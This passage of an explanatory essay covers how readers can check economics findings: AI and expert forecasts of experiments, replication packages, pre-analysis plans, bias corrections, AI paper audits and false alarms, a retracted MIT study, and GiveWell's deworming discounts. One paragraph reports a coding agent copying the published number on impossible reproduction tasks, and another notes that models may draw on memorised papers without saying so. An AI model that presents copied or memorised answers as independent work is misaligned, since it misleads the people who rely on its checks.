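Predicting an average effect is also easier than simulating people accurately. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith 2026), a Pew Research Center report, found that simulated survey respondents exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look almost universal. Such errors can cancel out in an experiment. If simulated people overstate their support for a policy by 15 points both with and without a persuasive message, the predicted effect of the message is still right. The errors won't cancel when the city wants to know whether the course helps women more than men. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) also reports that models which predicted economic field experiments had blind spots around gender, ethnicity and social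 norms.

Training AI models on people's real responses can improve their predictions. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained a small model on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. In studies it hadn't seen, its predictions matched the distribution of human answers 26% better than before the training.

### Whether the model has already read the result

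The main threat to all these tests is that the model's training data may have included the paper. The model would then be reproducing a known result, and its accuracy wouldn't show how well it can predict a trial that hasn't happened yet. Asking the model whether it has seen the paper isn't enough to rule this out, because it may use material from its training data without reporting it.

Hewitt and colleagues dealt with this by checking unpublished studies separately, and the predictions were still accurate. Vivalt combined several safeguards:

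1. Each model forecast only papers released after the date at which its developer says its knowledge ends.
2. The models had no access to the internet or any other tools.
3. Vivalt searched for earlier disclosures, for example in conference papers, abstracts and news reports, and excluded studies whose findings had already come out.
4. The models had to flag any result they remembered. They flagged none in the final sample but did recognise some of the excluded studies, so the question was worth asking.

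Vivalt also removed the papers that each model had predicted best, since their results would be the most likely to have leaked. The models still beat the benchmark on the rest. A few results may have leaked anyway, but leaks probably don't explain most of the models' accuracy.

Descriptions that mention a pilot can reveal part of the answer, but leaving out the papers with pilot results made little difference. The forecasts still benefit from the researchers' earlier work in choosing a promising programme, deciding what to measure and writing it all down.

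### What a correct forecast leaves open

Experts can correctly predict a study's result even when its causal conclusion is wrong. If trainees earn $1,200 more only because they are more motivated, as in the earlier example, an economist who knows the usual gap could predict it exactly, and traders could make money by betting that the finding will replicate. Accurate forecasts of randomised trials are better evidence that forecasters understand cause and effect.

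A forecast that a finding will replicate also doesn't show that the research is sound in other ways. The Center for Open Science reports that SCORE's measures of credibility were only weakly related to one another. A finding could replicate as forecast and still depend on one debatable choice in the analysis.

Correct forecasts do not show that economic theory produced them. Non-experts ranked DellaVigna and Pope's treatments as well as the experts did, and a language model may be relying on patterns in text that nobody has explained. This matters little to a city that wants a single forecast for an ordinary training course, but more when the policy is unfamiliar and the old patterns may not hold.

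Vivalt asks what economists gain from running experiments when AI can already forecast the results so well. One way to find out is to test whether each result differs from the forecast, rather than from zero. Evans and colleagues did this with human forecasts and found that results differed significantly from the average forecast more often than from zero. Forecasters therefore still learned a good deal from those experiments, even if it was only that the effects were smaller than they had expected.

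## What to check before relying on an economics paper

The quickest checks on an economics paper take a few minutes and require no statistical training, but the most informative ones can take years. A reader can start with the quick checks and stop if the paper fails them badly, or if the decision it would inform is too minor to justify further checking.

| Check | Cost to the reader | What it catches | What it misses |
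|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the claim with the table behind it | Minutes | Overstated or misreported results | Errors in the table itself |
| See whether the data and code are public, and whether the journal ran them | Minutes | Missing files, code that gives different numbers | Wrong code that runs, false data |
| Compare the paper with its pre-analysis plan | An hour | Outcomes and methods that changed after the researchers saw the data | Weak designs, vague plans |
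| Find a literature review that corrects for publication bias | Hours | A lucky or unusual study | Biases that all the studies share |
| Look for placebo and sensitivity tests, or run them | Hours or days | Bad comparison groups, fragile estimates | Problems that the tests are too weak to detect |
| Find or commission an independent reanalysis | Tens of dollars with AI, about two weeks with people | Coding errors, convenient choices | False data, biased samples |
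| Test the result on data the authors had not seen | Months or years | Luck and p-hacking | A bias that recurs in the new data |

### Reading the paper and its plan

The abstract of the training study reports a 10% gain in earnings. The results table might show that the gain applies only to people who found work, or only to women under 30, one of a dozen groups the researchers examined. The table should also give the standard error, which abstracts often leave out.

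Even the best journals publish papers whose text and tables disagree. In 2026 The Economist and Refine, a firm that verifies research, used AI models to check 100 randomly chosen papers that the top five economics journals accepted that year. The economist Tyler Cowen quotes the results in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (2026). The check flagged 4,158 issues, including some mismatches between text and tables, and found at least one grave error in one paper out of ten. A person checked the papers for serious errors, but some of the smaller issues may be false alarms.

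Readers shouldn't take an author's word that a result is robust. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) used AI agents to reanalyse ten papers from a leading management journal. Five of the papers explicitly called a result robust, but the agents' analyses of the same data did not support this.

The next step is to look for a replication package, the data and code files that many journals now require. Some journals also have a data editor, who enforces this requirement and usually runs the code before publication. According to *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, the share of papers with packages in 12 leading journals rose from 59% in 2014 to about 90% in 2021–23. Journals that appointed data editors made much of their improvement within a year of the appointment, which suggests that the editors helped.

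A replication package makes other checks possible but is weak evidence that the result is right. In the same project, papers that came with raw data or cleaning code were no more robust than the others. Journals usually exempt papers that use confidential data, such as tax records, from sharing it. Readers then can't be as sure that the analysis is correct, or even that the data exist, according to an earlier warning that appears alongside the blog post *Most Published Research Findings Are Directionally Correct* (2026). Confidential data can be excellent, so the best solution is for a second researcher with access to repeat the work. The Institute for Replication has offered $5,000 for many replications of this kind.

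In a pre-analysis plan, researchers write down their main outcome and method before they see the results, which should make p-hacking harder. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues tested this in *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, using 15,992 test statistics from randomised experiments published in 15 leading economics journals from 2018 to 2021. Preregistered experiments showed about as much p-hacking as the others, but those with a complete pre-analysis plan showed significantly less.

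Registration alone may do little because, according to the published version, researchers often register a study without a plan detailed enough to constrain them. The result for complete plans is encouraging, but careful researchers may be more likely to write them and might have p-hacked less anyway. A reader of a pre-registered study should therefore check that the result in the abstract is for the main outcome listed in the plan. If it isn't, the result may still be true, but its p-value is weaker evidence for it.

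### Reviews that correct for publication bias

A meta-analysis combines the estimates from many studies. Publication bias makes a simple average of them too high, but it usually inflates the estimates from small studies more than those from large ones, and some corrections use this pattern. Suppose training studies with a standard error of 4% find an average gain of 10%, and those with a standard error of 2% find 6%. A straight line through these points gives a corrected estimate of 2% at a standard error of zero.

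This correction goes too far if the small courses really were better, perhaps because each trainee got more attention. Other corrections have their own assumptions, and none of them helps if every study compares motivated trainees with less motivated people.

Corrections for publication bias don't seem to work very well. In 2020 Amanda Kvarven, Eirik Strømland and Magnus Johannesson compared 15 meta-analyses in psychology with large replications of the same effects. The average effects in the meta-analyses were almost three times as large, and three standard corrections did little to reduce the difference. A corrected meta-analysis is still better than an uncorrected one, but one large trial with a complete pre-analysis plan may be better evidence than either.

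### Placebo tests, reanalysis and new data

If a paper fails a placebo test, for example by finding an effect on earnings before the course began, that is strong evidence of a bad comparison. Passing is weaker evidence of a good one, because the test may be too imprecise to detect bias. A placebo estimate of 2% with a standard error of 4% isn't significantly different from zero, but it is also compatible with a bias of nearly 10%, which would account for the whole published effect. Authors also choose which placebo tests to report.

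Readers can do one kind of sensitivity test by hand. Suppose the training study was observational, and motivated people earn $4,000 more than others, as in the earlier example. Motivation could explain the whole $2,000 gain only if the share of motivated people were 50 percentage points higher among trainees than among non-trainees. A gap that large is hard to believe if the two groups have similar schooling and past earnings, but much easier to believe if they differ a lot.

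Other sensitivity tests need the data. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, used AI to test how dropping a single unit from an analysis changes its estimates. In 963 of 1,908 articles, this changed at least one reported estimate by more than 100%. A paper may report a hundred estimates, and one close to zero can easily change by that much, so the result is less alarming than it sounds. Readers need to know whether the estimate they plan to use is among those that change this much.

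A full reanalysis takes a team of people 13 working days on average, so it makes sense to search for an existing one first, though often there isn't one. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) points out that checking benefits everyone, but the person who does it has to put in the time and effort, may struggle to publish the result and may harm their career. A lack of published criticism is therefore weak evidence that a paper is sound.

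When a reanalysis disagrees with the original, it helps to know how much the analysts changed, because a finding that disappears after one small change is more doubtful than one that disappears after five. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* looked at claims that AI agents had reproduced. The original analysis supported the claim in 81% of cases when the agents applied the agents' preferred measure of uncertainty. On average, 64% of analyses supported the claim with one choice changed, and 47% did with three or more changed.

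The most demanding test is whether a paper's finding predicts data that its authors had not seen when they chose their analysis. Luck in the original sample or p-hacking is unlikely to produce a success, but a bias could if it is also present in the new data. A finding can also fail this test even if it was originally correct, as when investors trade on a published pattern until it disappears. The test used to be slow and rare, but Schwartz and colleagues mention a 2026 project in which Muravyev used AI to re-estimate 1,005 finance results on data from after the original sample period.

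### How well AI can check papers

AI was poor at checking papers in 2024. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from that year with 288 researchers in 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce a paper's results from its data and code and to look for errors.

| Team | Reproduced the results | Major errors found, on average |
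|---|---|---|
| People only | 94% | 1.70 |
| People using ChatGPT | 91% | 0.74 |
| ChatGPT with little human help | 37% | 0.23 |

AI has improved a great deal since. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested two coding agents on 54 papers, giving them the data and code. Claude Code fully reproduced 78% of the papers without help, and Codex 36%. Both agents used early 2026 models, and newer models are better. Apart from a few deliberately impossible tasks, the researchers chose papers whose results people could reproduce, so the figures measure the agents' skill, not the quality of social science.

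On the impossible tasks, Claude Code always detected that something was missing when it had only the data and code. When it also had the paper, it detected this only 63% of the time and otherwise tended to copy the published number. There were only ten such tasks, but it is still sensible for a reader who wants an independent check to hide the published results from the AI.

AI can also try to reproduce a paper's results without the original code. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) gave agents the data and a description of the methods from 48 papers. The three best agents got the same sign as the original for about 85–91% of coefficients. Most of the errors came from incomplete descriptions of methods in the papers, so a mismatch doesn't show that the original analysis was mistaken. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral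 sciences* (2026), AI reached the same conclusion as the original in 80% of the studies it could analyse, but closely matched the effect size in only 24%. Where human reanalyses were available, the AI agreed with the original at least as often as the humans did.

Newer AI models are much better at finding errors. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested models on policy-evaluation papers that each contained a known error. The best models of early 2025 found about 30% of the errors. By February 2026 the best found about five in six, and in July one found 99%. The price of finding half the errors fell about 90-fold in a year. But the models did worse when a paper contained several errors, and their stated confidence was a poor guide to which papers a person should check. The test covered only the types of error that the researchers had listed.

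Schwartz and colleagues used AI to rerun 4,452 replication packages from five leading economics journals. The AI flagged discrepancies with the published article or its appendix in 3,460 of them (78%). That count includes any mismatch, so it is far too high to use as the share of papers with wrong conclusions.

### False alarms

A tool that catches nearly every error can still be wrong about most of the papers it flags. Suppose 100 of 1,000 papers contain a grave error, and the tool flags 99 of them along with 144 (16%) of the 900 sound papers. Only 99 of the 243 flagged papers (41%) would contain a grave error.

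AI auditors can raise many false alarms, and how many depends on how people use them. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) had an AI auditor read scientific programs eight times each, and it flagged 69% of the correct ones at least once. After Dong reworded the task to make clear which part of the program to judge, that fell to 36%, but the share of real errors it caught also fell, from 88% to 73%.

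In November 2026, a widely shared post reported that AI had found 872 major errors in astrophysics papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) describes how an astrophysicist checked a few of them in papers he knew and found that they were not errors in the papers. A few examples can't show how many of the 872 claims were wrong, but experts had to spend time correcting the AI.

Asking several AI models to check a paper doesn't make the check fully reliable. Gao and Xiao gave 150 agents the same financial data and questions, and the agents disagreed because they made different reasonable choices. Having other AI agents review their work hardly reduced the disagreement. Showing them the top-rated reports reduced it a lot, but mostly because the agents imitated those reports. The agents also considered a narrower range of methods than human researchers had. A flagged error is best treated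 as a lead, and anyone who can read the table or run the code should confirm it before rejecting the paper.

### When the data may not be real

In November 2024 a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) posted a paper about an AI tool at an American company with more than 1,000 researchers. Its main findings were that teams using the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations (The Decoder, *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study*, 2025). The economists Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate, and David Autor praised the paper, and the press covered it widely.

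A computer scientist from outside MIT then raised concerns, according to Digital Watch's *Integrity concerns prompt MIT to reject AI innovation study*. In May 2025, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Acemoglu and Autor said the same and warned people not to rely on the findings. MIT did not publish the details of its review because of student privacy.

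Rerunning the code could not have settled whether the data were real, because code that calculates a 44% gain will do so whether the numbers came from a company's records or were made up. In Dong's tests, a program that traced every number in a report back to its source flagged all 49 reports that were inconsistent with their results files or logs, but none of the 25 in which the same false result appeared everywhere. An AI model that read the same material flagged 23 of those 25, so false results can leave clues for a reader who asks whether they make sense. However, Dong created these faults on purpose, and a careful forger might leave fewer clues.

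Praise from experts didn't help either, because people who admire a paper usually judge its question, method and argument, and take the data on trust. The praise and the news coverage relied on the same dataset, so neither was independent confirmation.

A better check would be to ask the company whether it supplied the data, or to have a second researcher get the records directly from it. Outsiders usually can't do this, but a journal could. Until somebody does, readers should be cautious about a striking result from a single unnamed organisation.

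### Turning the estimate into a local prediction

Suppose the training study has passed these checks. It reports a gain of 10% with a standard error of 4%, and the city wants to know what to expect. The calculation combines the shrinkage formula with the prediction interval from earlier sections:

1. Suppose the true effects of such programmes have a spread (standard deviation) of 4 percentage points around zero. This equals the standard error, so the estimate shrinks by half, to 5%.
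2. Some uncertainty about the original effect remains. Its standard deviation is √(4² × 4² ÷ (4² + 4²)) = √8, or about 2.8 points.
3. Suppose the effect in a new site differs from the original by a further spread of 4 points. The total uncertainty is √(8 + 4²), or about 4.9 points.
4. Zero is 5 ÷ 4.9, or about 1.02 standard deviations below the best guess, so the chance of any gain is about 85%. The published 10% is equally far above it, so the chance of a gain that large or larger is about 15%.

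The course must raise earnings by 6% to be worth its cost. The table shows how the answer changes with the assumptions.

| Spread of true effects | Spread between sites | Best guess | Chance of any gain | Chance of 6% or more | Chance of 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, around zero | 4 | 5% | 85% | 42% | 15% |
| 2, around zero | 4 | 2% | 68% | 18% | 3% |
| 8, around zero | 4 | 8% | 93% | 65% | 35% |
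| 4, around zero | 2 | 5% | 93% | 39% | 7% |
| 4, around zero | 8 | 5% | 72% | 45% | 28% |
| 4, around an average of 4% | 4 | 7% | 92% | 58% | 27% |

The published result is the same in every row, but the best guess ranges from 2% to 8%, so the city should spend some effort finding out what similar courses usually achieve. That can change its decision.

A larger spread between sites makes both losses and unusually large gains more likely, so it slightly raises the chance of reaching 6%. The average gain is still 5%, which is less than the course costs. The extra spread would be useful only if the city could try the course, measure the result and stop if it was poor.

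These figures also leave out disagreement between competent analysts. Including as much disagreement as in the earlier example would raise the standard error from 4 to 5 points and lower the first row's best guess from 5% to 3.9%. No such adjustment is reliable if the study has a serious bias of unknown size.

### How GiveWell discounts the evidence on deworming

GiveWell, which recommends charities, has made this kind of calculation about giving children pills for intestinal worms. Much of its support for deworming relies on an experiment that Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer ran in 75 schools in the Busia area of Kenya in the late 1990s. According to GiveWell (2016), their 2004 paper found that children came to school more after mass deworming, but their test scores did not improve. Untreated pupils at the same schools and children at nearby schools also benefited, probably because fewer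 people were spreading worms.

In 2015 epidemiologists including Alexander Aiken and Calum Davey published two reanalyses. They corrected coding errors, which weakened the evidence that nearby schools had benefited. They also analysed each year of the experiment separately, which weakened the evidence on attendance. Defenders objected that splitting the data by year reduces statistical power, and that the effect on attendance was clear when they analysed all the years together.

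Some press reports suggested that Miguel and Kremer had only recently released their data and code. According to a defence of the study on Medical Xpress (2015), they had shared both since January 2007 and had acknowledged then that a coding error made them overestimate the benefits to nearby untreated children. The dispute did not change many minds. The errors were real, but correcting the code couldn't settle much of the disagreement, which was about which analysis was reasonable.

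In its own review, GiveWell largely trusted the experiment, especially the later finding that the treated children earned more as adults. GiveWell's *How thin the reed?* (2017) then separately examined whether the result would hold elsewhere. The current discount reflects doubts about both the experiment and whether its result applies elsewhere.

*GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay* starts from a prior guess, made without the trial's result, that deworming raised the participants' later income by about 1%. The estimate from the follow-up surveys is about 10.9%. GiveWell's best guess is 1.4%, or 13% of the survey estimate. On these figures, the trial moves GiveWell's guess only about 4% of the way from the prior to the survey estimate, so the answer depends mostly on the prior. With a prior of 2% and the same weight on the surveys, the best guess would be about 2.4%.

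The second discount is for transfer. Worms were extraordinarily common in Busia during the experiment, partly because of an El Niño event, and GiveWell multiplies its estimate by a further factor to allow for lower infection in today's programmes. In one version of its model, this factor averaged about 0.12 for one large charity. Together the two discounts leave

*10.9% × 0.13 × 0.12 = about 0.17% of income.*

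For someone who would earn $1,000 a year, that is $1.70 a year. GiveWell assumes that the benefit lasts for 40 years of work, so the total is $68, or about $25 if the benefit starts after eight years and future money is discounted by 4% a year. Deworming pills are very cheap, so GiveWell can still recommend the programme even though it thinks the real effect will be much smaller than the published one.

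The assumption that the effect on earnings stays constant for 40 years is controversial because the measured effect fell from one follow-up survey to the next. GiveWell had treated the surveys as noisy estimates of one constant effect. The Happier Lives Institute's *Deworming and decay* argues that allowing for the decline would put many of the recommended deworming charities below GiveWell's usual standard of ten times the value of giving poor people cash. The surveys are too imprecise to show whether the effect is constant or declining, so the model should allow for decline, though it is hard to say how much.

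Waiting for proof wouldn't help much here, because if incomes vary as much as in the training example, a trial would need nearly four million people to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.17%.

### The costs of scrutiny

A sceptic who tries enough checks can make almost any finding look bad. If a true result has a 90% chance of passing each of 20 reasonable, independent checks, its chance of passing all of them is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Real checks overlap, so the chance would be higher, but a single failure still means little unless the sceptic also reports the checks that the result passed. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* warns that if readers expect every check to succeed, authors may report only the successful ones. Choosing the checks before seeing their results would guard against bias from both sceptics and authors.

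People can also choose whose work to check. Cowen (2026) quotes an AI audit of 138 papers by two economists who study inequality and taxation, in *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman*. Two AI models audited each paper separately, and a third agent tried to refute their findings. The audit flagged 2,035 problems and graded 147 as serious enough to change a headline number. It also reports that 97% of the larger errors with a clear direction overstated the paper's claim.

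If that figure is right, it would be a reason for concern, because random mistakes would weaken a paper's result as well as support it. But honest researchers also tend to miss mistakes that support the result they expect, as Ferman and Finamor found. Nobody can tell whether the two economists audited here are unusual without the same audit of other economists' work. Refine's check of randomly chosen papers flagged about 42 issues per paper, compared with about 15 here, although the two checks used different counting methods.

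A city deciding whether to run a course still has to predict its effects, even if it rejects every imperfect study. It will then rely on intuition, an official's past experience or a salesperson's claims, which have no standard error and usually no record of past mistakes. A weak study should change the city's estimate only a little, but that is better than ignoring the study.

Some researchers prefer to wait for many studies, because a single study can't show how much an effect varies between places. Others use rules of thumb. For example, *Most Published Research Findings Are Directionally Correct* suggests halving the published effect, but it also advises trusting whole literatures over single papers and large experiments over small ones.

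Halving the estimated effect is a good first guess for the training study, where it matches the shrinkage calculation. It would cut far too much from the estimate in the imaginary study of 90,000 people, which hardly needs to shrink, and far too little from the deworming estimate, of which GiveWell keeps only 13%. Halving also adjusts only the size of the effect, not the uncertainty about what it would be in a new place. Waiting for more studies avoids these problems, as long as the studies don't all share the same bias.

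A city can estimate the cost of waiting. In the last row of the table, the best guess is that the course raises earnings by 7%, one percentage point more than it needs to be worth its cost. For 1,000 participants who would otherwise earn $20,000, that is an expected surplus of $200,000 a year, which the city gives up if it delays the course for one group.

However, the gain has a 42% chance of falling short of 6%. On the same assumptions, a local trial of 900 people would be worth about $210,000 a year for each later group of 1,000, because the city could cancel the course if the results were bad. The trial is a good investment if the city expects to train ten more groups, but if it expects to train only one, waiting for the results is barely worthwhile even if the trial costs nothing.

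If more people apply than the course can take, the city can start now, give out the places by lottery and compare the winners' earnings with the losers'.
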